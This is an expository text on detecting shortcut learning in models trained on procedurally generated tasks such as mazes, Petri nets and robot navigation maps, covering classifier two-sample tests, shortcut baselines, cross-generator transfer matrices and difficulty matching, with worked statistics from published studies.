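Parts of a program can interact in ways that nobody would notice from reading it. *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator* (Smith and Whitehead, 2010) proposed measuring the output instead. The method is to choose some metrics, generate many levels, plot them as a two-dimensional histogram, and repeat with different settings. The region the levels cover is the generator's *expressive range*. The metrics should not be the generator's own settings, since the plot would then only show what the programmer had asked for.

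Smith and Whitehead tried this on Launchpad, their generator of levels for platform games, with 10,000 levels in most plots. They measured linearity, which is how closely the platforms follow a straight line, and leniency, a score for how many ways a level can hurt the player. The levels were strongly biased towards straight lines. Smith and Whitehead believe the cause was a small late addition to the code, which made each component slightly more likely to appear again after its first use. They had wanted recognisable patterns, but repeated upward jumps also form a straight slope. They write that they would never have realised this without the plots.

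Only about 100 of the 10,000 levels scored well on Launchpad's final quality checks, and those that passed the check for following a straight line were very linear. An evaluator should therefore plot the instances that survive all the filters, since the others never reach the model.

The share of dead ends and the length of the route would be good axes for plotting mazes. Large depth-first mazes would fall far from mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, while those made by Kruskal's would fall close to Wilson's. *Learning Constructive Primitives for Online Level Generation and Real-time Content Adaptation* (2015) similarly compared several Super Mario generators, using 200 levels from each.

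A plot shows differences only in the metrics on its axes. *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (2023) adds that a plot with two axes hides interactions among several metrics. Corner plots help a little. *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* (2025) describes them as showing each metric separately along a diagonal and every pair of metrics beside it.

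Expressive range analysis comes from game design, where levels have no correct answer. To look for shortcuts, an evaluator should make a separate plot for each answer and see where the plots differ. Correlations are a quick substitute. In the logic problems that Vompa and Tammet examined, provability had a correlation of 0.277 with the number of rules and 0.431 with the number of times the queried statement appeared. Neither count determines whether a proof exists, but a model could use both as shortcuts.

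### Training a classifier to tell two generators apart

With two generators for the same task, a classifier can search for differences that nobody thought to plot. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, give the procedure:

1. Take equally many instances from each generator and label each one with its source.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the source.
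4. Measure its accuracy on the $n$ instances set aside.
5. Compare this with guessing, which averages 1/2 with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$.

The accuracy has a direct connection to the total variation distance, which limits how far any model's scores can differ between the generators. If that distance is $D$, the best possible classifier is right with probability

$$\tfrac12(1+D).$$

On the 2×3 grid, the distance between Wilson's algorithm and depth-first search from A is 11/15, so the best classifier would name the right source 87 per cent of the time. The distance between Wilson's and Kruskal's is 3/70, so the best classifier would be right only 52.1 per cent of the time. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the power of the test, even that classifier would need about 4,700 test mazes for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

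By the same formula, if the best classifier could reach only 55 per cent, the distance would be 0.1, and no solver's scores could differ by more than 10 points.

In practice, nobody knows whether a trained classifier is the best possible one, so accuracy near chance may mean that the generators are alike or that the classifier is weak. High accuracy is also ambiguous, because the difference between the generators may be irrelevant to the task. For example, if one generator draws its walls a pixel thicker, a classifier can separate the two generators' outputs perfectly, but a solver may do equally well on both.

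As *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) points out, the test is valid with any classifier. A poor classifier only makes a real difference harder to detect. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, is convenient because it also ranks the features it relied on. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) objects that the test wastes the data used for training and has low power on small samples. This matters for a fixed dataset of a few hundred problems, but an evaluator who has the generators can make more problems.

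If the classifier succeeds, the evaluator can still focus on instances that could have come from either source. Overlap weighting does this by counting each instance in proportion to the estimated probability that it came from the other source, so instances with an obvious origin count for little. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) used such a check on a benchmark of price charts, some of which a program had edited to add or remove a trading signal. Vision-language models still failed to use the signal properly on the charts that looked natural, so odd-looking edits are less likely to have caused the failure.

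### Predicting the answer from surface features

A *shortcut baseline* is a simple model that predicts the answer from surface features alone. The evaluator picks features that should not be enough to solve the problem, trains the baseline on some instances and scores it on others. The evaluator usually compares this score with the majority-class rate, the score for always giving the most common answer. If 60 per cent of the answers are "yes" and the baseline scores 62 per cent, the features add two percentage points.

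This comparison can miss an artifact in the answers themselves. When a maze's exit is always on the right, a baseline that learns to answer "right" scores 70 per cent. Its gain over the majority-class rate is zero, because that rate is also 70 per cent, but its gain over guessing evenly among the four directions is 45 percentage points. An evaluator should report both gains.

One can also hide a part of the input that the task requires, instead of computing features. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text of questions about images and videos, without the images or videos themselves. It used *cross-validation*, which splits the questions into parts, typically five, and scores each part with a model trained on the others. On VSI-Bench, whose questions about rooms and objects in videos come from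 templates, this training raised the blind model's score by 17.9 points. A random forest trained on hand-made features scored 43.0, compared with 34.0 for answering by frequency within each question type. On questions about an object's size, the random forest relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object. Dishwashers, for example, barely vary in size.

Brown and colleagues also fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions that the same templates had produced from other scenes. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Most of the improvement therefore did not require the video, although this does not prove that the model ignored the video when it had one.

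### PetriBench: a small gain read against chance

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) includes a shortcut baseline for its own generator. A Petri net is a diagram of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others when they fire. The benchmark has 4,800 questions about generated nets, in six tasks.

The baseline used counts that anyone could read off the text of a question:

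- places, transitions and the arcs between them
- tokens at the start, and places with and without tokens
- the smallest and largest number of tokens in any place
- arcs that carry one token and arcs that carry two.

Koussios and colleagues fitted and cross-validated a separate linear model for each task. For tasks with numerical answers, the model also used the numbers in the question. The last column below converts the reported percentages into numbers of questions.

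| Task | What the model must decide | Gain over trivial baseline (points) | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 liveness | Whether a transition can ever fire | +4.00 | +24 of 600 |
| L4 liveness | Whether a transition can always fire again later | +2.50 | +15 of 600 |
| Minimum token steps | The fewest firings that put enough tokens in a place | +1.08 | +13 of 1,200 |
| Reachable markings | How many states the net can reach within a few firings | +0.08 | +1 of 1,200 |
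| Boundedness | Whether the number of tokens has a limit | −3.83 | −23 of 600 |
| Deadlock | Whether the net can get stuck | −4.83 | −29 of 600 |

All six results are within five points of the trivial baseline. The largest gain is four points, on L0 liveness, where half the answers are "yes". Guessing would get 300 of the 600 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{600 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 12.2$. The actual score was 324, about two standard deviations higher, and guessing would do at least this well about 3 per cent of the time. But there are four yes/no tasks, and the probability that guessing would do this well on at least one of them is about 10 per cent, so the gain could easily be luck.

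Testing the baseline on more instances would settle whether it beats chance. If its true accuracy is 54 per cent, it should get about 5,400 of 10,000 new questions right, eight standard deviations above chance. Even then, this shortcut could not explain much of a high score, such as the 91 per cent that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved on the hard L0 questions at its highest reasoning effort.

The scores below chance are odd, since the deadlock score is 2.4 standard deviations below chance. One possible cause is that the generator makes bounded and unbounded nets in pairs of similar size, and also matches the sizes of nets with and without deadlocks. If one net of a pair is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the linear model has been trained on a net that looks almost the same as the test net but has the opposite label. Keeping both nets in the same cross-validation fold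 would prevent this.

The small gain on minimum token steps may also understate how well the counts predict the answer, because the scoring accepts only the exact number. The generator builds longer solutions into larger nets. At the three difficulty levels, the nets average 46, 121 and 199 transitions, and the answers come from ranges centred on 35, 95 and 155. The transition count alone could therefore give a fair estimate of the answer. Measuring the average error as well would show how close that estimate is.

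The listed features also combine arcs that remove tokens with arcs that add them. In an unbounded net, some sequence of firings must add more tokens than it removes, so a baseline that counts the two kinds of arc separately might do better on that task. Koussios and colleagues conclude only that basic statistics of size, tokens and arcs are not enough to recover the answers, and this baseline could not support a much stronger conclusion.

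### Word counts and benchmark answers

An earlier survey found much stronger baselines. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, trained logistic regression on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, some generated and some not. Most of their feature sets recorded which words, word fragments or adjacent pairs appeared in a question. The others were measures such as readability.

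The number of choices varied between benchmarks, so they used Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed accuracy and $P_e$ is the accuracy expected by chance. With two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.2 corresponds to 60 per cent accuracy and 0.6 to 80 per cent. Nine of the 19 benchmarks had a kappa above 0.2. Corporate Lobbying (a set of legal questions) and SpaceNLI (a test of spatial reasoning) were above 0.6.

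Pacchiardi and colleagues then checked whether 44 language models did better on the questions whose answers the word counts had predicted. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did, but the evidence was only moderate, with adjusted p-values between 0.05 and 0.1. The predictable questions might also simply have been easier. The researchers call these findings inconclusive.

### What a baseline can miss, and what it can't prove

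A baseline that scores no better than chance shows only that it found no shortcut in the features it was given. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* using SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence so that the two words together revealed the answer, but each word alone appeared equally often with all three answers. A baseline that sees only one sentence learns nothing from its code word, while a model that sees both can score 100 per cent without understanding either sentence.

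The original data also contained clues of this kind. A model given only the second sentence was right 70.1 per cent of the time. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised its accuracy to 74.6 per cent, although the noun would seem useless to a person.

Balancing a generator's data can hide a shortcut in a similar way. Vompa and Tammet added altered logic problems with the opposite answers and nearly the same surface counts. The correlation between provability and the number of rules fell from 0.277 to 0.019 because a correlation of −0.247 among the altered problems cancelled the original one. A linear baseline would find almost nothing in the combined data, but a network that could tell original problems from altered ones could still use the number of rules in both groups, with opposite signs. Vompa and Tammet warn that non-linear models may exploit what remains. An evaluator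 can run the classifier test on the original and altered problems to see how easily a model could separate them.

A strong baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but a model trained on the full problem may not depend on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this on SNLI and a related dataset in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took 600 examples that a shortcut model had answered correctly from one sentence, kept that sentence, and rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed. A model relying on that sentence alone would keep giving the old answer. RoBERTa, a language model trained on the full examples, was right at least 75 per cent of the time on seven of the eight kinds of edit, but only 42 per cent of the time on the eighth, where the answer changed from "neither" to "implies". So it used the context in most cases, but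 the shortcut may still have affected some of its answers.

The opposite kind of edit changes the clue and leaves the correct answer alone. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies it to models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong. It moves one clue in the record of the run and keeps the error in place, so any change in the model's answer comes from the clue. To test a maze model suspected of preferring the larger branch at a junction, an evaluator could similarly enlarge the wrong branch without altering the route to the exit, then count how often the model changes its answer.

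## Designing a test across generators

Testing on a second generator changes many regularities at once, so it can expose shortcuts the evaluator never suspected, whereas changing one clue in an instance tests only one suspected shortcut. The score on the second generator can also drop for other reasons, and most of the work in designing the test goes into distinguishing those reasons from shortcut learning.

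### Stating the capability first

Before testing, the evaluator should write down the ability being tested, precisely enough to settle which instances are valid. For example, "It finds the shortest route between any two connected cells in a maze of up to 20×20 cells, written as text" covers mazes with loops, exits in any position and walls from any algorithm, so the score should hold up under all of those changes. It doesn't cover a 50×50 maze or a photograph of a maze. "It can solve mazes" is too vague to settle these cases. An evaluator who waits until the results are in will be tempted to dismiss the mazes the model failed as unfair.

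Kirk and colleagues rank such changes by how far they go beyond the training data. Suppose a model trains on small mazes with loops and on large mazes without them. A large maze with loops combines familiar values in a new way, which they call *combinatorial interpolation*. A maze larger than any in training requires *extrapolation*. They expect extrapolation to be hardest along a factor whose values have no natural order, and the choice of maze algorithm is such a factor. Some drop in performance on a held-out generator is therefore normal, and the evaluator needs to measure it and find its causes.

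### Choosing the generators

A good first choice is a generator that can produce the same outputs as the training generator but with different probabilities. Wilson's and Kruskal's algorithms can both make every perfect maze, so a method that is correct for all perfect mazes scores 100 per cent on both. If a model trained on one scores lower on the other, it must be failing on mazes that the new generator makes more often. The drawback is that the two kinds of maze look so alike that a model could rely heavily on a shortcut and its score would still drop only slightly.

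Two generators can also share a support in theory but produce no examples in common in practice. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) trained small transformers to work out which nodes of a 20-node graph are connected, using random graphs in which each possible link had a probability of 0.08. The transformers were almost perfect on held-out graphs of this kind. They got almost no graphs entirely right when the graphs consisted of two separate groups of ten nodes, with every node linked to all the others in its group. The training generator can produce such a graph, but the probability is less than 1 in 10<sup>97</sup>.

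The next step is a generator with a different support (the set of mazes it can produce). Depth-first search can produce only some of the mazes that Wilson's algorithm can, so it matters which one generates the training mazes. If a model is trained on depth-first mazes and tested on Wilson mazes, the test will include mazes that depth-first search could never produce. In the reverse test, every maze was possible in training, though extremely rare.

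Supports can also overlap partially. Recursive division starts with an open grid, builds a straight wall across it with one gap, and repeats this on each side. On the 2×3 grid, a common implementation can make eight of the 15 perfect mazes, and depth-first search from corner A can make four. They share only two mazes, and neither can make mazes with loops.

Human-made instances, such as mazes from puzzle books, make a good final check because they contain no generator's artifacts, although their designers have habits too. They are scarce, and accuracy measured on 50 mazes has a standard error of up to seven percentage points.

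### Holding everything else fixed

Generators written by different people usually differ in more than their algorithms. The Python package maze-dataset, introduced in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023), removes many of these differences. It stores mazes from all its algorithms in one format, which it can convert to pixels, a text diagram or tokens for a language model. It picks the start and goal uniformly at random from connected cells and finds the shortest route with A*, a standard search algorithm. It saves the generator's settings with each dataset. Kirk and colleagues recommend this general design, in which a program fills in the details while the researcher controls the main factors directly.

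The package can also filter out mazes whose routes are too short. Evaluators should use this filter carefully, because the same minimum length may remove far more mazes from one generator than from another.

Reading the code is worthwhile even when the generators come from a shared package. In version 1.3.2 of maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.generation.generators*, the function named after Prim's algorithm prints a warning that it doesn't implement that algorithm, then runs a variant of depth-first search. The function that picks the cell where carving begins never picks one in the last row or column, because its upper limit is one too low. On a 10×10 grid, this excludes 19 of the 100 cells. The error affects depth-first mazes, which depend on their starting cell, but not Wilson's algorithm, which is uniform whatever cell it starts from.

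The rules for placing a maze's start and goal are easy to overlook. *Performative Thinking* used the same rules for every maze algorithm except one, which came with its own procedure. A change in score on that algorithm's mazes could therefore come from the endpoints or the walls. Endpoint placement can have a large effect. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, one network's accuracy on mazes of the same size fell from 100 to 72 per cent when the start no longer had to be a dead end.

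A maze's position on the grid can also reveal which generator made it. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) placed each perfect maze at one of two offsets on a larger grid, chosen at random for Wilson's, Kruskal's and depth-first mazes alike.

*GraphBench* (2025), a benchmark of problems on graphs, tests models on graphs that are eight times as large as the training graphs and come from a different mix of generators. This is a demanding test, but a low score could be due to either change or both. Two extra test sets would separate the effects, one with larger graphs from the training mix and one with graphs of the training size from the new mix.

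### The cross-generator matrix

To build a *cross-generator matrix*, the evaluator trains one model on each generator, with the same architecture and training budget, and tests every model on fresh instances from every generator. The entry $A(i,j)$ is the accuracy of the model trained on generator $i$ and tested on generator $j$. Each row belongs to a training generator and each column to a test generator, so the diagonal holds the usual scores on held-out seeds. The *transfer gap* is

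$$G(i,j)=A(j,j)-A(i,j).$$

Both scores come from column $j$, so both models face the same instances. If those instances are hard, they are hard for both.

Researchers more often follow one model along its row and report $A(i,i)-A(i,j)$. That changes the test as well as the relationship between training and testing, as the following identity shows:

$$A(i,i)-A(i,j)=\big[A(i,i)-A(j,j)\big]+\big[A(j,j)-A(i,j)\big].$$

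The last bracket is the transfer gap. The bracket before it compares two models, each tested on the generator it was trained on, so it largely reflects which generator makes harder problems.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets whose test data differ from their training data, makes the same argument with photographs of wheat. Counting wheat heads is harder where farmers plant densely, so a model tested in such a region would score lower even if it had trained there. *WILDS* recommends measuring the reference score on the test distribution, but never uses the cleanest reference, a model trained only on that distribution, because the data are too scarce. Procedural generators avoid this problem because they can produce as much data as the test needs.

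Comparing within a column also reduces sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting two models' scores question by question when both have answered the same questions. If $r$ is the correlation between their scores, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2-2r\,SE_1\,SE_2}.$$

If two models score 80 and 70 per cent on the same 1,000 mazes, and their results on each maze have a correlation of $r=0.5$, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.4 points. Treating the scores as independent would give 1.9 points.

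The transfer gap also has a weakness, because the reference model may be using a shortcut. In the earlier maze example, the exit is always on the right, but the correct first step is to the right in only 70 per cent of the mazes. A model that traces the route in 60 per cent of the mazes and answers "right" in the other 40 per cent scores 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 88 per cent. When the mazes are given random quarter-turns, "right" is correct only a quarter of the time, so the same model scores 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 per cent. Suppose another model trains on the turned mazes, also traces the route in 60 per cent, and guesses at random among the four directions in the rest. It scores 70 per cent on both kinds of maze.

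| Trained on | Tested with exit on the right | Tested with turned mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Exit on the right | 88% | 70% |
| Turned mazes | 70% | 70% |

The model with the shortcut has no transfer gap on turned mazes, because the other model is no better at tracing. The model without the shortcut has a gap of 88 − 70 = 18 points on mazes with a fixed exit, because the artifact raises the reference score there. The shortcut is clear only in the top row, where accuracy falls from 88 to 70 per cent. The two scores in that row can be compared directly because a quarter-turn doesn't make a maze harder. For most pairs of generators, the evaluator has to match the difficulty deliberately.

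### Matching difficulty

Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of short mazes and 40 per cent of long ones, whichever generator made them. If generator $g$ makes 80 per cent short mazes, the model scores

$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.4=0.80.$$

If generator $h$ makes 30 per cent short mazes, it scores

$$0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.4=0.55.$$

The score drops by 25 points with no artifact involved.

*Difficulty matching* removes this part of the drop. The evaluator sorts the instances into difficulty classes $z$, measures the accuracy $a_g(z)$ in each, and averages these with the same weights $q(z)$ for every generator:

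$$A_g^q=\sum_z q(z)\,a_g(z).$$

Equivalently, each instance in class $z$ counts $q(z)/P_g(z)$ times, where $P_g(z)$ is that class's share of the generator's output. With equal weights for short and long mazes, the model scores 65 per cent on both generators.

Now suppose the model solves only 80 per cent of $h$'s short mazes and 30 per cent of its long ones. Its raw score on $h$ is 45 per cent, 35 points lower than on $g$. The matched scores are 65 per cent on $g$ and 55 per cent on $h$, so a 10-point gap remains at equal difficulty and needs another explanation.

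Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a more general version for cases such as an employment predictor that was 70 per cent accurate in West Virginia and 61 per cent accurate in Maryland. They weight the classes by

$$q(z)\propto\frac{P_g(z)P_h(z)}{P_g(z)+P_h(z)},$$

which favours classes that both generators produce often. In the original example, this puts 58 per cent of the weight on short mazes, and the model scores 69 per cent on both generators. No choice of weights helps with a class that only one generator can produce, since the other has no accuracy to compare.

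"Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift" splits a drop in performance into three parts: a larger share of hard but familiar cases, a changed relationship between the features and the answer, and poor results on rare or new cases. In generated puzzles, the full puzzle determines the answer, so the relationship between them can't change. But if the evaluator describes each maze only by its difficulty, the second part measures the drop in performance between mazes of equal difficulty, which is the drop a shortcut would cause.

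Route length is a natural measure of difficulty for mazes. *MazeEval* (2025), which tests language models on mazes, also records the grid size and the number of decision points (cells with more than two open directions). But it generates only five mazes of each size, so the standard error for one size can be as large as 22 percentage points.

With 1,000 instances, the usual formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ gives a standard error of 1.3 points for a score of 80 per cent and 1.6 points for 55 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals are about ±2.5 and ±3.1 points. Reweighting can increase the standard error. If $g$ supplies 800 short mazes and 200 long ones, weighting the two lengths equally makes the 200 long mazes count for half the score, and the standard error rises to 1.8 points. The difference between the matched scores on $g$ and $h$ then has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a gap of less than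 about four points could be due to chance.

An evaluator who can run the generators should instead keep generating mazes until each class reaches its quota. With 500 short and 500 long mazes from each generator, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.8 points. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) did this for depth-first mazes, with a quota of 300 for each class of longest corridor.

These formulas assume independent instances. If a test contains four rotated copies of each of 250 mazes, and a model always gets all four copies right or all four wrong, the true standard error is twice what the formula gives for 1,000 mazes. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates both paired and clustered standard errors.

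Difficulty matching also goes wrong when the measure of difficulty is noisy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, studied a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its makers had matched it to the original by how often people agreed with each photograph's label, but image classifiers still scored 11.7 points lower on it. Only a few people had rated each photograph, and the new photographs came from a pool with lower agreement on average. The measured agreement for those that matched the originals was therefore more likely to be too high by chance. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

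Route length has no such noise, since a program can compute it exactly. The problem returns if the evaluator rates each maze by whether a few reference models solve it. If they all fail a maze, the failure is more likely to be bad luck when the maze comes from an easy generator. Rating the chosen mazes again with fresh runs would reveal the mismatch.

### Four map generators and five robot policies

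Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, trained simulated robots to drive to a goal without hitting anything. The robots sensed their surroundings with a laser scanner and knew the direction and distance of the goal, but had no map. Four generators supplied the training maps:

- *Sparse* scatters obstacles around an open space.
- *Maze* carves a perfect maze and then removes some walls.
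- *Graph* joins random points with corridors that meet at irregular angles.
- *WFC*, short for Wave Function Collapse, fits tiles together by rules about which may be neighbours. Its four presets include a warehouse and a labyrinth.

Jestel and colleagues trained a separate policy (the network that steers the robot) on each of four generators, and a fifth on all four. They trained each policy with three random seeds and tested it on 1,000 maps from each generator. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, averaged over the training seeds, with the transfer gap in brackets.

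| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | WFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 (71.8) | 49.6 (47.3) | 50.5 (42.9) |
| Maze | 84.6 (14.9) | 75.1 | 65.5 (31.4) | 41.9 (51.5) |
| Graph | 93.6 (5.9) | 50.9 (24.2) | 96.9 | 80.4 (13.0) |
| WFC | 98.7 (0.8) | 58.9 (16.2) | 93.5 (3.4) | 93.4 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

The sparse-trained policy succeeds on 3.3 per cent of mazes, against 75.1 per cent for the maze-trained one, a gap of 71.8 points. On sparse maps, the maze-trained policy trails by only 14.9 points. Reading along the rows, which compares each policy's scores on the two map types, would give different results. The sparse-trained policy drops by 96.2 points from its own maps to mazes, but 24.4 of those points reflect the fact that even the maze-trained policy scores lower on mazes than the sparse-trained policy does on sparse maps. The maze-trained policy scores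 9.5 points higher on sparse maps than on mazes, which hides how far it trails the sparse-trained policy there.

Most of the gaps are far too large to be sampling error. With 1,000 maps, the 14.9-point gap has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Training seeds are a bigger source of variation, since the maze-trained policy's average over the four generators had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across its three runs. Jestel and colleagues report that the policy trained on everything overtakes the maze-trained policy on mazes, but its lead of 1.6 points is too small to establish that.

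The design should also have used the same range of gap widths for every generator. The gap the robot has to pass through ranges from 0.5 to 1.25 metres on sparse and maze maps, but from 0.7 to 1.25 on graph maps and from 0.55 to 1.0 on WFC maps. About 27 per cent of maze maps therefore have narrower gaps than any the graph-trained policy saw in training. Jestel and colleagues attribute its collisions in mazes to the unfamiliar right-angled passages, but narrow gaps may explain some of them. Rescoring all the policies on maps with gaps between 0.7 and 1.0 metres would remove this difference.

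Their experiments check difficulty with a simple controller that follows a precomputed route at a fixed top speed. At 1 metre per second, it succeeds on 96.8 per cent of mazes and 92.5 per cent of WFC maps, so nearly all the maps are passable. At 2 metres per second, it succeeds on 0.8 per cent of mazes and 2.8 per cent of WFC maps. Which type of map is harder depends on how the robot drives, so no single number can describe a map's difficulty for every policy.

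The other difficulty is finding the route. Jestel and colleagues trained a policy on all four generators, and its success on mazes rose from 70.3 to 98.8 per cent when they gave it directions along the planned route.

The policy in the bottom row of the table had the best average, 91.5 per cent, and Jestel and colleagues conclude that training on diverse generators is essential for generalisation. But this policy had trained on all four generators, so its scores on held-out seeds don't show transfer to a new generator. They do show that one network can learn all four kinds of map at once. The trials on a physical robot come closer to a test of transfer. The same policy reached its goal in a room cluttered with tables, traffic cones and footballs, which had not appeared in its training. In a hand-built maze, it drove into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal. These were individual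 runs, so they give no success rate.

### Leaving one generator out

*Leave-one-generator-out testing* would measure transfer directly. The evaluator trains on every generator except $j$, tests on $j$, and repeats this for each generator. If $A(-j,j)$ is the resulting score, then

$$A(\text{all},j)-A(-j,j)$$

is the benefit of having trained on $j$ itself. For the robots, this would take four more policies, each trained on three generators. The evaluator would have to decide whether to remove the labyrinth preset from WFC when mazes are held out.

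Training on several generators also gives the model more varied data than training on one, as *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) notes of the same approach for planning problems. Training on a single generator does little to favor the general method over a local regularity. Training on several favors the general method to the extent that the generators' artifacts conflict.

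*PulseGuard* (2026) applied leave-one-out testing to a detector of fake videos, whose generators are AI programs that animate a face. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random fake above a random real video, so guessing gives 0.5. Fakes from Real3DPortrait were the easiest to detect when the detector had trained on them, with a score of 0.937, but the score fell to 0.730 when it hadn't. Fakes from another program, FLOAT, were harder to detect even with training, but the score fell by only 0.020 without it. A high score on a familiar generator can therefore depend heavily on that generator's fingerprint.

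The held-out generator's output must differ from that of the training generators. Holding out Kruskal's algorithm achieves nothing if the training set includes Prim's algorithm with random wall weights, which makes the same mazes. To deal with individual duplicates, *When Are Predictions Enough?* (2026) removed training examples whose features matched those of any held-out example.

The evaluator must also avoid using the held-out generator to make decisions about the model, such as when to stop training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes an alternative, which is to leave out each training generator in turn and choose the settings that work best on average across the generators left out.

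The results of repeating the test for eight generators aren't independent, because any two of the eight training sets share six generators. *When Are Predictions Enough?* warns that ordinary significance tests can understate the uncertainty in such cases.

### Four reasons for a lower score

A model that does well on problems from its training generator and badly on problems from another may have learned a shortcut, but three other explanations are common. The new problems may be harder, the input may look unfamiliar, or the model may have learned a correct method that works only on problems the training generator can produce. The table lists a control for each.

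| Cause | Example | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The model answers "right" because exits were always on the right | Change the suspected regularity and keep the difficulty the same | The errors follow the change |
| Greater difficulty | The new mazes have longer routes | Match difficulty, and train another model on the new generator | The gap closes at equal difficulty, and the other model struggles too |
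| Unfamiliar input | The new program draws thicker walls | Redraw the old mazes in the new style | The model fails on mazes it used to solve |
| Method valid only on the training support | The model fills in dead ends, which fails on mazes with loops | Test on different weights over the same support, then add loops | The score holds until the loops appear |

Briefly training the model on the new distribution gives further evidence of whether it failed because the input was unfamiliar. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) describes three outcomes. If the model recovers on the new problems and keeps its score on the old ones, the original training data were probably too narrow. If it doesn't recover, the model itself has a weakness. If it gets worse on the old problems, the two distributions conflict. Recovery doesn't rule out a shortcut, since a few hundred turned mazes might teach a model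 that exits can move. Redrawing the old mazes is a cleaner control because the task stays the same.

A method that works only on the training support also counts as a shortcut if the stated capability covers mazes with loops. It is still worth distinguishing from a bias toward answering "right", because it never fails on a perfect maze. Researchers can also identify it by programming the suspected method and comparing its answers, including the wrong ones, with the model's. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* did this for dead-end filling and found that one network gave the same output as the algorithm on 98.8 per cent of 143,000 mazes.

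The controls can be combined to investigate why the sparse-trained robot succeeds on only 3.3 per cent of mazes. Greater difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since the maze-trained policy succeeds on 75.1 per cent of the same maps. The sparse-trained robot collided in the other 96.7 per cent of its runs, and Jestel and colleagues describe it as driving straight at the goal without avoiding the walls. Yet it must be able to avoid some obstacles, because it succeeds on 99.5 per cent of sparse maps. It may have learned to swerve around small objects and then head for the goal again, which works when obstacles are scattered. Or laser readings with walls on every side may be too unfamiliar for it to steer properly.

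Two further tests could separate these explanations. On maze maps where a straight corridor leads from the start to the goal, a robot that heads for the goal should succeed, while one confused by the surrounding walls should still crash. On a sparse map with one long wall in front of the goal, a robot that heads for the goal should fail, while one confused by maze walls should do better because the surroundings are mostly familiar.

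## Maze solvers tested on mazes from other algorithms

Researchers who train maze solvers often make the training and test mazes with a single algorithm. Depth-first search is a common choice, perhaps partly because it is fast. In tests by Ivanitskiy and colleagues, it took about 0.14 seconds on average to make a maze larger than 32×32 cells, while Wilson's algorithm took 4.5 seconds. Two studies have tested solvers on mazes made in other ways. Both found large drops in accuracy, but only some of these drops suggest that the solvers had learned shortcuts.

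### Two transformers and five generators

*Beyond Semantics* trained two transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes each, one on mazes made by Wilson's algorithm and the other on random-wall mazes. The random-wall generator turns between 30 and 50 per cent of the squares into walls, picks a start and a goal, and tries again if there is no route between them or the problem is too easy. Every maze fits a 30×30 grid, and the model receives it as text listing the start, the goal and the position of each wall.

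Each training example also included a *trace*, a record of how the search algorithm A* solved the maze. At every step, A* explores from the square with the lowest sum of steps from the start and estimated steps to the goal. The trace has an entry for each time A* adds a square to its list of candidates and each time it explores from one. The trained model writes its own trace and then a route. The route counts as correct if it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, even if it isn't the shortest.

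The researchers tested both models on 1,000 mazes from each of five generators. The table gives the percentage they solved.

| Training mazes | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random walls | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |

Two of the columns include a model trained on that column's generator, so they give transfer gaps. The random-wall model scores 39.1 points below the Wilson model on Wilson mazes, and the Wilson model scores 56.2 points below the random-wall model on random-wall mazes. The random-wall model's own score drops only 15.4 points from random-wall mazes to Wilson mazes, but this understates the transfer gap because the model scores low even on random-wall mazes.

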